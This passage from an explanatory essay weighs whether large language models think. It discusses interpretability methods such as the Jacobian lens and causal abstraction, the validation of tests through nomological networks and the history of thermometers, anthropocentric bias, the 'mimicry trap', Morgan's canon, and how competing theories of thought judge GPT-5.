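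People use heuristics in arithmetic too. Someone who sees 36 + 59 = 84 may reject it because an even number plus an odd number can't be even. She is still thinking, because she can explain why the heuristic works and can add the numbers properly if needed. So finding a heuristic in a network doesn't rule out thought, but it does mean that the network's right answers can't be evidence of anything more general.

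### Concepts that the model could report

A model might do most of its processing automatically and reserve something closer to deliberate thought for harder tasks. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence for this division in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory in neuroscience that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and makes a small amount of information available to all of them through a shared "workspace".

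Gurnee and colleagues looked for concepts that a model was in a position to put into words, even if it didn't. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activity would affect the final layer, both at that token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in this layer's activity)

J is a large grid of numbers. If we multiply a layer's activity by J and convert the result into word scores as the model normally does, we get a list of words that the activity tends to make the model say at some point. J is averaged across prompts because a pattern of activity might lead to a certain word in one prompt by accident.

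This method is called the Jacobian lens. Asked to count to five and "introspect deeply", Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply counted, but the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts". In other cases, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code or recognised a face. Only a few such words were strongly active at a time, and they appeared mainly in the middle layers.

When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model could still write fluently, understand its input and draw many automatic inferences, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. If a model can converse fluently without the activity that complex reasoning needs, its fluency is poor evidence of such reasoning. Almost any damage to a network is likely to affect hard tasks before easy ones, so the result is most convincing if an equally large disruption elsewhere in the network does less harm to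 reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude has everything the neuroscientific theory requires. In the brain, information enters the workspace after a competition and then circulates, whereas in a single pass through an LLM it moves in only one direction. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. The lens is limited to concepts that a single token can express, though they describe extensions to longer phrases.

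Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, examined these claims in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They say that they discussed the work with Lindsey over several rounds, and that Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions. The method can also be applied to models from outside Anthropic, and the tutorial *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

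As with the planted concept of bread, a word can be active in a model without the model having made a judgement. If Claude has judged that some code has a bug, that judgement should affect what it does next, for instance by leading it to correct the faulty line and leave the others alone. Researchers can therefore use lists of active words to form hypotheses about a model's thoughts, but they need to alter the activity to test them.

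### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz bring many of these findings together in a theory of machine understanding. They define understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers:

| Tier | What the network connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of the same thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| State of the world | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | Othello-GPT's board |
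| Principled | Many facts under one rule | Addition by rotation |

They think language models have all three tiers, but that even the highest exists alongside memorised text and shallow rules of thumb. They call this a "motley mix" and compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. For example, when Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it combines one path that makes sports in general more likely answers with another that links Jordan to basketball.

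Researchers can sometimes separate recall from reasoning in a model. Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that removing the parameters that mattered only for particular inputs made models much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved their logical reasoning. If all of the models' reasoning were recall, it should have become much worse too.

A good mechanism doesn't guarantee a good answer, though. Beckmann and Queloz describe studies of syllogisms (arguments with two premises) in which researchers found a circuit that responded to an argument's logical form. Other mechanisms, which responded to how plausible the content was, sometimes overrode it. The 1983 experiment on believable conclusions found a similar bias in people, so the bias doesn't distinguish thinkers from pattern matchers.

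Beckmann and Queloz think humans differ from LLMs in their ability to notice when a rule of thumb is misleading and look for a simpler principle that explains more. They doubt that LLMs do this well, partly because LLMs had trouble discovering new rules in Chollet's ARC puzzles. That evidence is out of date, because models such as Opus 5 now solve most of the puzzles.

If LLMs mix thinking with pattern matching, then asking which of the two an LLM does is too coarse. It may think about one problem and recall the answer to the next, or do both at once, as Claude did with the Dallas question. A mechanism found for one question may not explain another.

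### Finding an algorithm that isn't there

Current methods explain only part of what a large model does. Lindsey and his colleagues said that their diagrams gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases are among the successes. The diagrams also describe a simplified substitute for the network, so some of the computation is missing from them. Even the features may be misleading, since Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders could extract apparently meaningful features from networks with random parameters.

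Researchers test whether a network follows a particular algorithm by translating the network's activity into the algorithm's variables. They change a variable, translate it back into activity and check whether the network now gives the answer that the algorithm would give. If this works reliably, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simplified description that correctly predicts the effects of such changes. A commenter on Leiter Reports thinks causal abstraction is more useful to investigate than whether LLMs interpolate.

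Sutter and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that the test becomes trivial if researchers place no limits on the translation, because under reasonable assumptions they can then match any network to any algorithm. One algorithm they tested completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". With a flexible enough translation, language models with random parameters got a perfect score on the test for this algorithm, even though they couldn't do the task at all.

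A flexible translation between a network's activity and an algorithm can itself perform the computation. As long as different inputs produce different activity, the translation can recover the input from the activity, calculate the algorithm's answer, and set the activity to whatever makes the network produce that answer. The result then depends on what the translation computes rather than on anything the network was doing.

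Philosophers have raised a similar worry for decades. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that even a rock would count as running any simple program if you interpreted its physical states in a suitable way. Chalmers replied that, to run a program, a system would also have to respond correctly to inputs it hasn't received, which rules out most rocks.

One reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple translations, such as linear ones. A linear translation can't do much calculation of its own, so a good result is more likely to reflect what the network calculates. But a network could use a real algorithm and encode it in a complicated way, which a linear translation would miss. Othello-GPT's board and the multiplication networks both looked messy until researchers found the right description, and they can't know in advance whether a simple one exists.

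Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) suggest connecting the question to generalisation and prediction. On this approach, a translation should also work for inputs and interventions that the researchers didn't use to construct it. This requirement makes it harder to fit a translation to a few convenient cases, though it won't always detect a translation that has learned to do the task itself.

Another check is to try the translation on a random network. If it works as well there as on the trained network, its success has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about how the trained network works. The best results are stronger evidence than this. The flexible probe was far more accurate on the trained Othello network than on an untrained one, and a linear probe later found the same board. The researchers could also derive the modular addition network's rule from its parameters. Sutter and colleagues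 have therefore shown that a successful match isn't enough by itself, but they haven't shown that every match is worthless.

### Which mechanism would be thinking

Even a complete and correct description of a mechanism would not settle whether the mechanism amounts to thinking. The network that adds by rotation seems to meet the working definition, because it has states that stand for numbers and combines them according to which numbers they are. But a clock also adds hours by rotation, and hardly anybody would say that a clock thinks.

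Training arguably selected the network's states for carrying information about numbers, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's account requires for the states to be really about numbers. But a clockmaker selects gears for much the same reason, so this requirement doesn't distinguish the network from a clock. We can either accept that thinking can be extremely simple or ask for more than the working definition does.

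Flexibility is one natural addition. The rotation network can use its state for 53 only to add, whereas a person who thinks that Dallas is in Texas can use that thought to work out Texas's capital, its governor or whether it borders Mexico. Gurnee and colleagues report that the concepts they found can also contribute to different tasks. Flexibility comes in degrees, so there may be no exact point at which a mechanism becomes complicated enough to count as thinking.

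Association could still explain the Dallas result. California and Sacramento appear together in many texts, so replacing Texas with California might have produced "Sacramento" through learned association. An experimenter could rule this out by giving the model facts that contradict what it learned. Suppose the prompt says that Texas has moved its capital to Waco and Ohio has moved its capital to Toledo, then asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Learned associations favour Austin. If the model answers "Waco", and then "Toledo" when the experimenter replaces its internal representation of Texas with that of Ohio, its answer depends both on which state it represents and on what it has just read.

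The mechanism might still be simple. Many LLMs contain circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict what followed it. A similar circuit could match the internal state for Texas to the earlier mention of Texas and copy "Waco" from there. But the question never mentions Texas, so the circuit would have to use what the state represents to make the match, which is what the working definition requires.

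## Validating a test without an agreed theory of thought

To find out whether a test detects thinking, we would try it on cases where we already know the answer. People are the only cases of thinking that everyone accepts. To extend the test beyond people, we would have to know what makes them thinkers, which might be what they can do, how their brains do it, or what it feels like to be them. Knowing that would require a theory of thought, and we wanted a test because people disagree about such theories.

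A follower of Searle would reject any test that a computer could pass just by running a program, while a strict follower of Turing would reject any test that used evidence from outside the conversation. Each could say that the other's test measured the wrong thing, so more test results wouldn't settle the argument.

### Measuring something nobody can observe

The simplest way to validate a test is to compare its scores with an independent measure, which psychologists call a criterion. An employer can check a typing test by timing the same people at work. Nobody has an independent measure of anxiety or intelligence, so *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) described another method. Researchers write down what their theory predicts about the thing they want to measure, then check whether the scores match. Scores on an anxiety test should rise before an exam,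 fall after a sedative and be unrelated to height. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of predicted relations a nomological network. If the predictions come true, that is evidence for both the test and the theory.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies this method to reasoning in LLMs:

1. Start with a network. Freiesleben borrows one from a leading theory of human abilities, in which reasoning is made up of narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism. It should go together with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
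2. Build a test for each task. Its questions should represent the whole task, and its scores should agree with those from other tests of the same task. If people mean to use the scores for something, such as choosing a model to fill in tax forms, the scores should predict success at that too.
3. Combine the tasks into a reasoning score, and check whether the scores of many models are related to their other abilities as the network predicts.
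4. If they aren't, revise the tests or the network.

The fourth step is the hardest. Some studies suggest that LLMs can reason very well but have very poor working memory. Perhaps the reasoning tests measure something other than reasoning, or perhaps LLMs need less working memory to reason than people do. Freiesleben would suspect the tests first, because AI researchers have only recently begun to validate them.

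The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the thing it measures exists and causes the scores, so correlations are never enough. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for research on LLMs, where the known mechanisms mostly explain narrow abilities such as addition. He may be right about what researchers can achieve at present. But asking whether a machine is thinking means asking what causes its scores, so a test for thinking eventually has to meet Borsboom's standard.

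### Thermometers before a theory of heat

Physicists once faced a similar circular problem, which the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer is accurate if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, but nobody could check that without an accurate thermometer.

People began with their own sense of hot and cold, and made thermometers that roughly agreed with it. They then looked for fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Early candidates included the melting of butter. Boiling water was better, but its temperature also varied, because it depends on air pressure and because carefully heated water can get well above its usual boiling point before it boils. The steam above the water was steadier. People could detect these variations even with an inaccurate thermometer, as long as it was sensitive enough to show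 a change.

Thermometers still disagreed between the fixed points. When a mercury thermometer read 50 on a scale from freezing to boiling, an alcohol thermometer read about 44. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same kind to see which kind agreed best. Mercury thermometers made from different types of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, so they couldn't all be right. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when they contained air of different densities. Regnault could make this comparison without a theory of heat. By then, people had also begun to use thermometers to correct the sensations they had started from. Lukewarm water, for example, feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one.

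Researchers could easily copy Regnault's check by having two teams independently write tests of whether a model revises its conclusions when somebody corrects a premise. If the tests ranked the same models differently, at least one would be wrong. If they agreed, they might still share a flaw, such as letting a model pass both with the same rule of thumb.

The comparison with temperature has limits. People agreed that stones and water both have a temperature, and they could put the two in contact to see which warmed the other. We have no such agreement that an adult and an LLM both think, and no similar way to compare them directly. "Thinking" may not refer to a single quantity.

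### Trying the tests on agreed cases

To check a test, we need some cases that clearly involve thinking and some that clearly don't. Adults belong in the first group. Most psychologists would add infants and crows, though with less confidence. Infants can't follow instructions, so researchers often measure how long they look at something, assuming that they look longer at what surprises them. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools and use one tool to fetch another, as the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro notes in *The Mimicry Trap*. Quanta Magazine reports that Melanie Mitchell wants to adapt methods from research on babies and animals to AI, because she regards all three as kinds of "alien intelligence".

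The second group includes Block's lookup-table machine and a simple word-frequency model, which picks the answer whose words often appear near those in the question. The table combines experimental results with predictions based on how these two machines work.

| Test | Adult | Infant | Crow | Word-frequency model | Lookup-table machine | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes with some prompts |
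| Altered problems | Mostly passes | Some wordless ones | Some wordless ones | Fails | Passes | Varies by model |
| New problems | Passes | Some wordless ones | Some wordless ones | Fails | Passes | Often passes |
| Explaining its answers | Often inaccurate | Can't | Can't | Can't | Convincing but false | Often inaccurate |
| Correcting a premise | Passes | Can't take it | Can't take it | Fails | Passes | Often passes |
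| Having senses and a body | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mostly no |
| Tracing the mechanism | Not yet possible | Not yet possible | Not yet possible | Fails | Fails | Passes in some cases |

A conversation test gets three of the five agreed cases wrong, because it fails the infant and the crow and passes the lookup-table machine. Self-explanation is unreliable even in adults. Gilestro describes patients who had surgery to separate their brain hemispheres. When researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right hemisphere, the patient got up and walked. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, hadn't seen the word, and the patient explained the walk as a trip to get a drink.

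Tests that use new problems do better. If researchers use wordless versions, these tests misjudge only one agreed case, the lookup-table machine, which can't exist. Passing a real machine that relied on thousands of shortcuts would be a more worrying mistake, but the table of agreed cases includes no such machine, and the word-frequency model is far too easy to catch to stand in for one.

Researchers could build a better control from the small network that learned to add modulo 113. It first memorised sums and later used a rule, so saving a copy at each stage would give them one network known to memorise and another known to use a rule. Any test meant to distinguish recall from rule-following should give different results for the two copies. This would calibrate the test for one kind of pattern matching, but it wouldn't show whether following such a rule is thinking.

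A test for senses and a body classifies all five agreed cases correctly, but so would a test for blood. All the agreed thinkers are animals and all the agreed non-thinkers are machines, so any test that distinguishes animals from machines will look perfect. A robot vacuum cleaner would pass the test for senses and a body, though hardly anyone believes it thinks. With only five cases, a test could also succeed by luck. One that got each case right half the time would have a 1 in 32 chance of classifying all five correctly, and the chance that at least one of seven such tests would do so is about 20%.

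One remedy is to use episodes instead of creatures as fixed points. The same adult can work out the answer to an unfamiliar problem and then recite the alphabet. Both episodes involve the same brain, body and upbringing, so a test that distinguishes them must be detecting something else. Testing for senses and a body fails because the adult has them in both episodes. Tracing the mechanism looks promising because it rejects both machines for the right reason, but nobody can yet trace a human thought in comparable detail, so we don't know that it would pass a thinker.

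### Why a test may not transfer

A test could perfectly distinguish when people are thinking from when they aren't, and still mislead us about models. Vocabulary is a good indicator of general ability in people, partly because people who learn easily pick up more words. A dictionary contains more words than any person knows, but it hasn't learned anything. Models learn from an enormous number of human answers, so the usual signs of thought in people can appear in a model without the cause they usually have in people.

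A score can improve while the ability it is meant to measure seems to be missing. In the game between an employee and an employer, Sohail and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash earned an average of 14.2 points in the ordinary version and 22.4 when it had to predict the employer's choice first. But its predictions were less accurate than coin flips. Groups of players who changed their choices more often also tended to earn more, so the extra step may have helped Gemini by making it less repetitive.

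The questions in a test may also fail to correlate in a machine's answers as they do in people's. If several questions measure the same trait, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, checked this for two personality questionnaires by comparing answers from 365 people with about 400 sets of answers from each of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4).

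People who scored higher on honesty and humility tended to score lower on four unpleasant traits, such as sadistic cruelty, with correlations from −0.33 to −0.57 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). In GPT-3.5 the correlations were about +0.4, so its more "honest" answers went with crueller ones. The older version of GPT-4 had the expected negative correlations, though they were mostly weaker than in people. A researcher who looked only at these correlations between total scores might conclude that the questionnaires worked on GPT-4.

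Peereboom and colleagues analyzed the answers to individual questions using factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. When people answered, the groups mostly matched the traits the questions were meant to measure. For both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first group consisted almost entirely of questions worded so that agreeing lowers the score, whatever trait they were meant to measure. The models' answers seem to have varied with the wording more than with any trait. The researchers call traits inferred from such scores "cognitive phantoms".

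Their method treats one model's repeated answers as a population. But if one person filled in the same questionnaire 400 times, we wouldn't expect factor analysis to recover the structure of human personality either. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the correlation between honesty and cruelty should at least have kept its sign. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing different models. It gave 45 questionnaires to 50 LLMs and found that one dimension dominated the differences between the models, although the questionnaires covered subjects as varied as values, cognitive style and well-being.

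These were personality questionnaires. Reasoning tests might transfer better because they have right answers, but we can't assume so. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends the same kind of check for benchmarks of abstract abilities such as reasoning, whose scores should correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities and with nothing else. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) include the use of benchmarks designed for humans among five human-centred assumptions that may be holding the field back.

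Tests designed for humans aren't a gold standard even for humans. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists carry out the validation programme that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### The opposite mistake

A test can wrongly fail a machine that thinks, as well as pass one that doesn't. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers explain away a model's successes more readily than its failures. One version of this bias, which they call auxiliary oversight, is taking a failure as proof that an ability is missing when something else got in the way, and they describe three kinds of obstacle that can do this.

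A model may fail a test because the task demands a skill unrelated to the one being tested. Hu and Frank tested grammar by asking models which of two sentences was better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". Models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences, because judging sentences on request is a separate skill. Lakretz and colleagues found that people, who had received training and feedback, beat language models at matching subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples as a substitute for that training, they did as well as people or better.

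The model may also need more computation than the test allows. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can process a problem repeatedly before it writes anything. They gave it a sentence about somebody who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks".

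Finally, one mechanism can interfere with another, as memorised sums did in the modular addition network after it had learned the rule.

Millière and Rathkopf's second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a machine lacks an ability if it doesn't perform the task the way humans do. The network adds by rotating around a circle, which hardly any people do, but its method works on sums that weren't in its training data, and that generality is what competence at addition requires.

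If researchers can blame every failure on an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing, no failure counts against a model. Such an explanation is worth taking seriously only if it predicts that performance will recover when the obstacle is removed, as it did in Lampinen's examples. Researchers also have to decide which skills are irrelevant to the ability. Counting letters may be irrelevant to seeing an analogy, but it's harder to argue that keeping track of a character's beliefs is irrelevant to predicting what she'll do.

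### The mimicry trap

Gilestro thinks that some sceptics could never be satisfied by any performance. In his terms, they are caught in the mimicry trap, which has three elements:

- They are committed in advance to the view that a certain kind of being can't have some ability.
- The being does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else.
- They reclassify the evidence as imitation, so their view never has to change.

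Gilestro's most disturbing example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose poems were so accomplished that local printers refused to believe she had written them. In 1772, eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and signed a statement that the poems were hers. Thomas Jefferson still maintained that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the arguments, and that nothing in the debate about AI is comparable to what was done to enslaved people.

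Gilestro finds the same pattern in his own field, the study of insects. Bumblebees can learn to roll a ball to a target for a reward by watching another bee. The observers then rolled the nearest ball, although they had seen the other bee move one further away. They weren't copying exactly, yet he says some people still dismiss such behaviour as reflex.

Gilestro then uses Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more things than we need, against the sceptics. Suppose that "real" intelligence needs some essence that doesn't affect a system's behaviour or internal mechanism. Every observation is then equally likely whether or not the system has the essence. The ratio in the odds formula is therefore always 1, so no observation can change the sceptic's odds.

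This is a good argument against an undetectable essence, but most hypotheses about pattern matching don't posit one. A network that recalls an answer works differently inside from one that uses a rule of thumb or one that works from what its states represent, and the right test will often produce different results for each. Scepticism about language models also has a basis that Jefferson's prejudice lacked, because developers trained the models on human writing. Gilestro accepts that a machine's history is evidence, but asks how much weight it should keep as other evidence accumulates. He suggests imagining that the same model arrived on an alien probe and we knew nothing about its training. If we would then credit it with intelligence, we should be able to say how much its history has changed our minds and why.

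### Morgan's canon and what a sceptic owes

Scientists who study animals have a traditional rule for such disputes. In 1894, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that we shouldn't explain an action by a higher mental ability if a lower one could explain it. Morgan had watched his dog Tony learn, by accident and repetition, to open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought that Tony understood latches. Morgan later added that his rule doesn't exclude the higher ability if we have independent evidence that the animal has it.

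Critics have objected to the rule on several grounds. The primatologist Frans de Waal argues that when two related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simpler assumption is that their motives are similar too. His argument doesn't apply to LLMs, which share no ancestors with us. The philosopher Elliot Sober, whom Millière and Rathkopf quote, thinks we need no special rule against bias in either direction, because "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism."

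Morgan's canon is also hard to apply to a neural network, where it isn't obvious which explanation is lower. Association seems a lower process than inference, but a network that handled every case by association might need thousands of separate links to do what one rule does. In modular addition, a network needed smaller parameters to apply the rule than to memorise the sums. The lower explanation therefore may not be the simpler one. The canon is most useful as a reminder to check how a behaviour was learned, as with Tony and the latch, before attributing it to understanding.

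Gilestro asks sceptics to say what would change their minds, and sets three conditions for the answer. It must describe something researchers could measure, which rules out "genuine understanding". Meeting the standard must also count in favour of a person or an animal. The sceptic must set the standard before seeing the results.

A sceptic who thinks that LLMs only associate could meet all three. She might predict that if researchers tried the test on 200 pairs of states with invented capitals, such as Waco for Texas, the model would usually name a capital it had learned in training. She could agree to accept that the model infers in cases like these if it named the right invented capital at least 90% of the time. Similarly, a believer who attributes every failure to formatting, short answers or interference should say which failure would count against their view.

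Gilestro doesn't think all sceptics are in the trap. He takes seriously the objections that LLMs lack contact with the world, goals of their own or any recognition of the rules their language follows, provided sceptics say what evidence would count for or against these objections. His conclusions are about intelligence, which he defines by what a system can do. A sceptic who asks how the system does it isn't necessarily avoiding the evidence.

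### Ways out of the circle

**Adopt a theory.** We could pick a theory of thought and accept its verdict. Each theory calls for a different test:

- On the working definition, researchers should find out whether the steps depend on what the states represent.
- Stoljar and Zhang's theory makes it relevant whether most of the system's inferences are correct.
- For Gottlieb and colleagues, association between genuine representations is enough, so researchers need only find those.
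- Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would look for rules of inference built into the system.
- Searle would look for the right physical powers, which nobody knows how to test for.

We can estimate the chance that a machine thinks without being certain of one theory. Suppose someone gives the working definition a 50% chance of being right, Searle's theory 30%, and Stoljar and Zhang's 20%, and puts the chance that a certain model thinks at 60% on the first theory, 0% on the second and 50% on the third. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 40%. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, similarly argues that most leading theories of the mind either imply that current models can think or make it likely enough to take seriously. The 40% figure is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. The calculation also assumes that the theories are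 about the same thing, so it doesn't work if Searle and Gottlieb simply mean different things by "thinking".

One approach is to treat thought as a natural kind, which might be identified the way gold was. People could recognise gold long before they knew about atoms. They started with typical samples, and chemists later found what most of these had in common and that some weren't gold. Millière and Rathkopf recommend using human abilities as a starting point for the search, but not as a condition for success. Researchers would revise their tests, their list of abilities and their accounts of the mechanisms together, as physicists revised thermometers and their theory of temperature together. Researchers might also find that thought isn't one kind. Chemists found that "jade" covers two different minerals, and "thinking" might cover several processes that happen to occur together in people.

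One approach is to ask whether attributing thought to a machine is useful. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by supposing that it has them. It is much easier to predict a chess program's next move by assuming it wants to protect its queen than by studying its code. Sohail and colleagues did something like this when they fitted several models to each player's choices in a game. In one model, the player had no beliefs about the opponent and just learned which choices were rewarded. In another, the player had beliefs about what the opponent would do. In a third, the player also considered how their own choices would affect the opponent's. The third model fitted people's choices best.

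This suggests testing a system by seeing how much better we predict it when we attribute thoughts to it. The lookup-table machine is an awkward case for this test, because we could predict its replies very well by supposing that it thinks like Block's Aunt Bertha. Dennett could answer that no such machine will ever exist. But even if attributing thoughts to a system helps us predict its answers, that doesn't establish what causes them.

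In 1964, Hilary Putnam asked whether robots whose psychology was organised just like ours would be conscious. He concluded that the question called for a decision rather than a discovery, and that it would be better to say yes. We might say the same about thinking. We decided that aeroplanes fly and that submarines don't swim, without learning anything about submarines. But LLMs aren't organised just like us, so Putnam's reason for saying yes doesn't automatically extend to them. Masley points out that people also draw conclusions from the word. Many who deny that AI can think go on to infer that it can't discover anything new, or that it can't plan and so isn't dangerous. A decision to use or avoid the word would be a bad one if it led people to false conclusions like these.

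Researchers could stop asking whether a system thinks and ask narrower questions, such as whether it tracks changing facts, revises its conclusions when a premise changes or notices a false premise. They can design controls for each of these abilities, and a system can have some without others. This is probably the most productive course for research, and Freiesleben's network is one way to organise it. It doesn't fully avoid circularity, because each narrower ability needs its own validation. It also leaves open whether having all these abilities amounts to thinking.

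### If thought requires consciousness

Some philosophers hold that nothing can think unless it is conscious. If so, every test of thinking must also test for consciousness. If an unconscious machine could do everything a conscious one does, by the same mechanism, every test result would be equally likely from either machine, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. Even the agreed cases would become less certain, since people are more confident that crows solve problems than that crows are conscious.

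The effect depends on what "conscious" means. Masley follows Block in distinguishing phenomenal consciousness, having experiences, from access consciousness, having information available to many parts of a system at once. Researchers can test for access by looking inside a network, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they looked for concepts that Claude could put into words. They have no comparable test for experience. Masley argues that our thinking mostly doesn't depend on consciousness, and that where it does, it needs only the kind of access current models can have.

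The masked "if p then q" experiment also counts against the consciousness requirement, because people drew an inference from something they hadn't consciously seen. A defender could answer that the inference counted as a thought only because it happened in someone who is otherwise conscious. This reply is compatible with the experiment, but the defender would then have to explain what consciousness contributes to an inference that happened without it.

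### One model under each view

The verdict on OpenAI's GPT-5 depends heavily on the choice of approach. With a persona prompt, it often passed for human in conversation, and it did about as well as people or better in the two strategy games. Outsiders can't examine its parameters.

| Approach | Does GPT-5 think? |
|---|---|
| The working definition | Unknown without evidence from inside the network |
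| Thinkers are rational | Plausibly, if its beliefs are about the world; no, if they are about words, as Stoljar and Zhang hold |
| Association is enough | Probably, if it represents things at all |
| Searle's causal powers | Not by running a program, and nobody can test for anything more |
| Natural kind | No verdict until researchers know what human thinkers have in common |
| Usefulness | Yes, at least for predicting how it plays these games |
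| Decision | Whatever we decide, though some decisions would mislead people |
| Separate capacities | It adapts well to opponents, but without added software it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next |
| Access consciousness required | Unknown without evidence from inside the network |
| Experience required | Unknown, and no current test would settle it |

The verdicts differ although every row relies on the same results. Three of them would probably change if OpenAI let researchers examine GPT-5's parameters. Researchers could then look for representations, check whether the model's steps depend on them, and see how widely information is available within the network. Better scores in conversation or strategy games would change very little, because they don't address the reasons some approaches still yield no verdict.
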